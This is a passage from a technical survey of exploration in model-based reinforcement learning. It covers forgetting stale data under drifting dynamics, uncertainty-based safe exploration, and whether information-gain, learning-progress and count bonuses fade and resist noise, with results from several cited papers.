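Here fₙ is the true dynamics in episode n, and the sum measures how much the dynamics have changed since the oldest episode in the data. The factor ξ grows with the amount of data the agent keeps. More data reduce the first term but can increase the second, so the agent has to discard old data.

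Iten and colleagues propose two ways to do this. R-OMBRL deletes all its data every H episodes, and SW-OMBRL keeps only the most recent w episodes. Both then plan with the same sum of reward and uncertainty as SOMBRL. For R-OMBRL, the regret compared with the best policy for each episode's own dynamics is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

N · √(Γ³/H) + Γ · H^(3/2) · P,

where P is the total change in the dynamics over all N episodes, and Γ is the maximum information gain from H episodes. The first term is the cost of repeatedly learning from little data, and the second is the cost of trusting old data. Setting Γ and P to 1 for simplicity, an agent with 10,000 episodes faces the following trade-off.

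| Episodes between resets | Cost of little data | Cost of old data |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2,000 | 125 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 500 | 8,000 |
| 10,000 (never resets) | 100 | 1,000,000 |

If H grows roughly like √N, the regret grows like (1 + P) · N^(3/4), apart from a power of Γ. This is sublinear only if the total change P grows more slowly than N^(1/4), as it does in a system that changes and then settles. If a machine wears at a constant rate, P grows in proportion to N, and no choice of H would give a sublinear bound. The agent's model always lags slightly behind the machine, so the agent loses some reward in every episode.

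In a test with GPs, a pendulum's motor gradually lost half its strength, starting in the tenth episode. Plain SOMBRL never adapted, and its regret kept growing linearly, while both forgetting methods recovered. Tests with neural networks on a pendulum, a half-cheetah and a one-legged hopping robot gave similar results. As long as the dynamics stayed constant, all the methods performed about equally well.

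Besides deleting data, the neural-network agents occasionally moved their model and policy parameters 20% of the way toward new random values, which also helped them forget. The GP test is therefore clearer evidence that old data are the problem.

Starting in the fourteenth episode, the researchers reduced the real car's maximum throttle until drifting no longer worked and the car had to park normally. After 30 episodes, R-OMBRL could park the car, but plain SOMBRL could not. Iten and colleagues tuned the reset period and window size by hand and tested only gradual weakening. They left for future work sudden or repeating changes and a rule for deciding when to forget.

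### Uncertainty as a safety limit

An agent can also use the confidence band to avoid unsafe states. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, use a GP to enclose the plausible states at each step of a plan in an ellipsoid. Every ellipsoid must lie within the safety constraints, and the last must lie in a region where a backup controller is known to keep the system safe. If the band is calibrated, the system stays safe with high probability, although in their experiments they fixed β at 2 instead of using the more cautious value from the theory. On a pendulum that had to be kept from falling, the agent gained the most information when it planned four steps ahead. Shorter plans could not go far from the safe region, and with five steps the last ellipsoid was often too large to fit back inside it. The method in *ActSafe*, which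 explored a pendulum without violating its constraints, starts from policies known to be safe and accepts a new one only if it would satisfy the constraint under every plausible model. As the uncertainty shrinks, more policies pass this test, and after a fixed number of episodes the agent switches to the task reward. With GPs, it earned a lower reward than less cautious methods because of this caution. With camera images, it greatly reduced violations but did not eliminate them, and it first needed 200,000 steps of practice in which safety did not count.

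## Noise, and whether the bonus fades as the model learns

An information-gain bonus should shrink to zero where the agent has learned the dynamics, and it should not reward randomness. Exact information gain meets both requirements, as the example of the two buttons showed, but the approximations that agents compute do not always meet them. Predictive entropy keeps rewarding noise, and the Dynamic Bottleneck's divergence can stay high in situations the model already predicts well. However, CIG kept nearly all its coverage when a noisy television was present.

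### Which bonuses provably fade

Caron and colleagues prove that the information gain from a transition goes to zero as data accumulate. They assume that the next state is an unknown function of state and action plus Gaussian noise, and that the agent's prior gives some probability to dynamics arbitrarily close to the true ones. The agent's beliefs then concentrate on the true dynamics. Its prediction for the next state approaches the distribution of the noise alone, so the difference between H(y | D) and H(y | f, D) goes to zero. The value of a policy with the bonus included therefore approaches its value for the task alone.

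They also give a rate. For a GP with a Matérn kernel whose smoothness α matches that of the dynamics, the gain shrinks at least as fast as

n^(−1/(2 + p/α)),

where n is the number of transitions and p is the number of state and action dimensions. Halving this bound takes 2^(2 + p/α) times as much data. With α = 5/2, that is about nine times as much for a pendulum (p = 3) and about 3,100 times as much for the half-cheetah (p = 24). At a single point that the agent visits repeatedly, the gain falls much faster, roughly as 1/(2N) after N visits. The slow rate is the price of learning a whole function from scattered data. It also assumes passive sampling, in which earlier results do not influence where the next sample comes from. An exploring agent may do better, but the theorem does not cover it.

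A bonus based on visit counts also fades, usually as 1/√N. It needs no dynamics model, but it treats each state–action pair separately and so cannot use the smoothness of the dynamics. A prediction-error bonus, by contrast, is not guaranteed to fade in a noisy environment.

Caron and colleagues checked this on a version of the car in the valley where the noise was greater at higher speeds and near the valley floor. While the car acted at random, they recalculated three bonuses every 64 steps, using an ensemble as the model. Information gain fell toward zero in nearly the same way whether the noise varied or was constant. Prediction error and predictive entropy levelled off well above zero, and predictive entropy stayed higher when the noise varied.

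### Planning with a bonus that fades

Their own method, PTS-BE (Predictive Trajectory Sampling with Bayesian Exploration), trains a policy on trajectories simulated by the dynamics model, adding the expected information gain to the predicted reward. In the noisy valley, it simulated ten 100-step trajectories at a time. The table shows how many of 20 runs solved the task within 1,000 steps.

| Bonus in PTS-BE | Constant noise | Varying noise |
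|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 17 | 18 |
| Predictive entropy | 10 | 8 |

The result for varying noise matches the theory. The gap under constant noise is more surprising, because entropy and information gain should then rank all choices in the same order. But the agent's networks have to estimate the noise, and their estimates can vary from place to place even when the true noise is constant. Under constant noise, a model-free agent that received either bonus only after each transition never solved the task.

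Tests in four simulated mazes separated the effects of planning and the bonus. Planning without the bonus helped little, and adding the bonus to a model-free learner was also less effective than combining it with planning. The gap was smallest in a maze without obstacles. On a chain of 50 states, PTS-BE explored only slightly better with a GP than with an ensemble, so the ensemble's rougher uncertainty estimates did little harm in such a simple environment.

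### A reward that changes while the agent learns from it

Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms assume that a given action in a given state always brings the same reward, apart from chance. Information gain also depends on what the agent has already observed, so a reward based on it changes as the agent learns.

In the earlier GP example, with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, ten visits to one point bring 3.45 nats in total, or 0.35 per visit, but the eleventh brings only 0.05. An agent that estimates the bonus by averaging its past rewards would expect about seven times the actual bonus. The error also spreads to other states, because the estimated value of each action on the way to that point includes the outdated bonus. Recomputing the bonus for stored transitions, as MaxInfoRL does, corrects the rewards immediately, but the critics still need time to adjust.

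In principle, the agent could treat its beliefs as part of the state. Caron and colleagues define a "hyper-state" that combines the environment's state with the agent's beliefs about the dynamics, so the bonus is a fixed function of the hyper-state. But the space of possible beliefs is far too large for an ordinary learner. A version that takes less computation adds only the statistics that determine the bonus, such as visit counts, to the agent's input.

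Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, instead keep everything that defines the bonus fixed for a window of 1,000 steps, then update it all at once. Within a window, the learner has an ordinary problem with a fixed reward. In an exact version of the algorithm, each round of value updates multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor, here 0.9, so seven rounds more than halve it. But the bonus cannot fade within a window, so the agent can keep collecting it for something it has just learned, and the reward jumps when the window ends.

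### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

The bonus should also last until the agent has learned the dynamics, since a bonus that was always zero would pass both tests and be useless. Whether it lasts depends on calibration, meaning how well the model's predicted uncertainty matches its actual errors.

A GP's uncertainty shrinks too early if its length-scale ℓ is too large. Suppose the dynamics vary with a length-scale of 1, but the agent assumes 5, and it has one observation on each side of a point, both at distance 1. With the same prior and noise variances as before, the GP's standard deviation at the point is 0.08 and the information gain is 0.23 nats. With the correct length-scale, these would be 0.60 and 1.80 nats. The typical error of the GP with the wrong length-scale is also about 0.60, nearly eight times its standard deviation. With a fixed kernel, the GP's variance does not depend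 on the observed values, so the bonus shrinks as nearby observations accumulate, whether or not the predictions are right.

If the length-scale is too small, the GP assigns high uncertainty to every new point, and the bonus persists in places the agent could already predict. Noise can cause this error when the agent fits the length-scale to its data, because the GP may fit random scatter as rapid variation in the dynamics.

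Ensembles can also overestimate or underestimate uncertainty. In the pushing task with a slippery floor, the networks' errors nearly tripled while their disagreement fell. Furutanpey and Dustdar saw a larger drop in disagreement among five networks that estimated future reward. On one task, average disagreement fell from about 6 × 10⁻⁴ early in training to 5 × 10⁻⁷ near the end, because the networks were learning from similar targets and their estimates converged.

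An ensemble can also reward randomness if its noise estimate is wrong. Suppose each of many networks learns from a different resample of ten visits. Their predictions vary by roughly a tenth of the noise variance, which is 0.001 in a quiet place with noise variance 0.01 and 0.1 in a noisy place with noise variance 1. With the correct noise variance for each place, the Gaussian formula gives about 0.05 nats in both. An agent that uses 0.01 everywhere gets 1.20 nats in the noisy place. That bonus still fades, but it takes about 1,000 visits to fall to 0.05 nats, instead of ten.

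### Rewarding improvement in prediction

Schmidhuber's proposal of 1991, to reward a decrease in prediction error, avoids estimating uncertainty. Random images are as hard to predict after training as before, so they should earn nothing. Hou and colleagues built a modern version called Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), which uses two networks. A dynamics model predicts the next observation. An error model predicts the logarithm of the squared error that the previous version of the dynamics model would have made in the same situation. The bonus is

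r = (predicted log error of the previous model) − (log error of the current model).

If the squared error in some situation falls from 0.25 to 0.10, the bonus is ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92. For a coin toss, the average log error stays the same, so the bonus averages zero, although the bonus for a single toss can be positive or negative.

LPM could instead store the previous dynamics model and compare the two errors directly. Hou and colleagues prove that, in their theoretical version, the difference between the errors can be negative even when the agent has gained information, and that averaging over the earlier errors prevents this. The averaged bonus is at least the information gain divided by a constant, and under certain conditions the bonus is zero exactly when the gain is zero. They call the bonus a monotone indicator of information gain, but a lower bound does not show that a larger bonus means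 a larger gain. The proof also averages over all the models in the agent's prior, whereas the error model learns from the recent errors of a single network.

The equations suggest another weakness, which is that the bonus can be negative when the agent first enters a new region. The error model has trained only on familiar places, so it may predict a small error there even though the actual error is large. The bonus should turn positive once both networks have trained on the new data.

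In a test with handwritten digits, one image was always followed by itself and another by a random digit. The LPM bonus reached zero for both after about 150 training steps. AMA, which subtracts an estimate of the noise from the prediction error, took about 400 steps to do the same. EDT, which rewards states that are far from earlier ones in the episode, kept giving a higher bonus for the random digits.

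Hou and colleagues also measured how much of the state space an agent covered in the valley task. In the noisy version, an extra action replaced the observation with random numbers. The table gives the average coverage over five seeds.

| Bonus | No noise | With the noisy action |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
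| AMA | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error on controllable features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

LPM lost the least coverage when noise was added. Without noise, it covered clearly less than ensemble disagreement, and with noise, its lead was well within the spread between runs. The disagreement bonus here was the raw variance of the ensemble's predictions, which stays larger in noisy places until the networks have averaged out the noise. This may explain much of the drop in coverage for ensemble disagreement.

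In a 3D maze with 2,176 positions, LPM covered the most positions with noise, and EDT was slightly ahead without it. LPM scored best in four of six Atari games. When idle actions replaced the screen with a random photograph, LPM's score fell by 3.9% in Space Invaders and rose by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the LPM agent started scoring within 20 million steps, while RND needed at least twice as many. The bonus declined as the agent ran out of new things to learn, then spiked when it entered an unseen region. A good bonus should behave this way, but the game has little randomness, so it tests only whether the bonus fades.

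### Estimating information gain without a dynamics model

PRIME, the method of Furutanpey and Dustdar, does not predict the next state at all. It aims to maximise

I(θ; S′ | s, a, D) − λ · E[H(S′ | s, a, θ)],

the information gain about the dynamics parameters θ minus a penalty for randomness. Once the agent has learned the dynamics, the first term vanishes and the second favours actions with predictable results. This goes further than ignoring noise, since the agent avoids it. A task that rewards a risky action would then suffer.

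Furutanpey and Dustdar first derived an estimate of the gain from disagreement among value networks, but this is the signal that collapsed. In practice the bonus comes from a visit count N:

0.405 · tanh²(1/√(N + 1)).

It is 0.235 before the first visit and 0.004 after 99. For large N it shrinks as 1/N, like an upper bound on information gain that Marc Bellemare and colleagues derived for counts in 2016. The formula does not give the gain itself.

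The experiments used two small grids without task reward. In one, the agent could catch six butterflies that moved at random. In the other, it had to find the exit of a maze. The table shows averages over 15 seeds. For the maze, it uses each run's best 20-episode stretch.

| Method | Butterflies caught per episode | Best success rate in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| PRIME | 3.47 | 79% |
| RND | 3.26 | 100% |
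| Ensemble disagreement | 1.72 | 100% |
| Rewarding familiar states | 2.71 | 1% |
| Random actions | 2.29 | 0% |

PRIME did reasonably well on both tasks with the same settings, but so did RND, a simpler method. The tests also provide little evidence about noise. The count includes the agent's position, its action and the number of butterflies left, but not where the butterflies are, so the designers had removed the random part by hand. Caught butterflies did not return either, so the noise ran out during an episode. Furutanpey and Dustdar acknowledge that they have not yet tested whether PRIME avoids lasting noise.

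By the end of training, PRIME reached the maze's exit in only about 4% of episodes. The other agents without task reward declined in the same way. Once the bonus has faded, an agent is no longer rewarded for returning to the exit unless there is a task reward.

### Agents that decline to investigate

A bonus can fail even when the agent computes it exactly and finds the policy that maximises it. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) construct small environments in which such an agent passes up available information.

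In the main example, a machine has an alarm that may ring once, after a delay the agent does not know, or never ring. The agent first makes a permanent choice to inspect the machine or play. If it inspects, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display then stays off. If it plays, it learns nothing about the alarm at first, but the display keeps showing digits the agent can control and colours chosen by coin toss. The agent already knows how the display works, and it can hear the alarm in either case.

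Viteri and colleagues say that one policy explores at least as well as another if its data can be used to simulate the other's data to any desired accuracy, whatever the truth about the machine. By this standard, inspecting is strictly better than playing, because an agent that inspected can simulate the display readings with coin tosses, while an agent that played can never simulate the answer that inspecting gives. After any finite silence, the alarm might still ring later.

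An agent rewarded for surprise still plays. The first reading has an entropy of two bits either way, but each later display reading brings one bit of surprise if the display is on and none if it is off. The table shows what several bonuses lead to. Its last three rows come from separate environments with three or five states, where one action reveals an unknown fact about the dynamics.

| Bonus | What an agent that maximises it does |
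|---|---|
| Visit counts | plays, if it plans at least 64 steps ahead |
| Surprise at the observation | plays |
| Empowerment (influence over future observations) | plays |
| Entropy of visited states | never takes the revealing action |
| Entropy of actions and next states | takes it with probability 1/3 |
| Diversity of skills | takes it with probability at most 1/2 |

The predictive-entropy bonus in MOPE2 is the expected value of surprise, so the same argument applies to it. Empowerment rewards the agent for keeping the display responsive. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) describes a similar problem, in which an agent can stay in a small area as long as many different states are within reach.

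Information gain about the dynamics passes this test unless the agent maximises the undiscounted total over infinite time. Inspecting gives one bit immediately, while playing gives none. After the first chance for the alarm to ring, an inspecting agent has gained 1.5 bits on average and a playing agent 0.81. After ten chances, they have gained 1.999 and 1.993. Inspecting is ahead after any finite number of steps and under any discount factor below 1. Over infinite time, the undiscounted total is exactly two bits for both choices, so maximising it does not rule out playing.

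The tie arises because there are infinitely many possible delays. Viteri and colleagues prove that total information gain always increases when exploration strictly improves, if the number of possible dynamics is finite and each has positive prior probability. The proof assumes exact beliefs, so it does not apply to an agent with a miscalibrated ensemble.

Other measures of how far beliefs move can fail even with finitely many possibilities. In another example, the agent can either learn four unknown bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. The table compares these two choices using the definitions in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* and the square root of information gain, which is the ideal bonus in *Dynamic Bottleneck*.

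| Bonus, summed over steps | Four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain (bits) | 4 | 3 |
| Squared change in probabilities | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Absolute change in probabilities | 1.88 | 3 |
| Hellinger distance, squared | 1.5 | 1.76 |
| Square root of information gain | 2 | 3 |

The last three bonuses favour learning less, because several small steps earn more than one large one. Information gain avoids this because the gains from successive observations add up to the information in the whole set. Taking the square root removes that property, so an agent maximising even an exact version of the Dynamic Bottleneck's ideal bonus would choose the three bits here.

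Viteri and colleagues also consider compression progress, a relative of the learning-progress bonus that rewards an agent for finding a shorter description of its data. In their example, an agent chooses between two buttons. One reveals an unknown fact about the environment, and the other shows the result of a coin toss. Every later observation repeats the first. A compressor with no information about which button is which receives the same kind of data from both, one random bit followed by copies. For at least one of the two possible arrangements, a policy that maximises compression progress therefore presses the uninformative button, and the agent learns to predict its observations perfectly without learning anything about the unknown fact.
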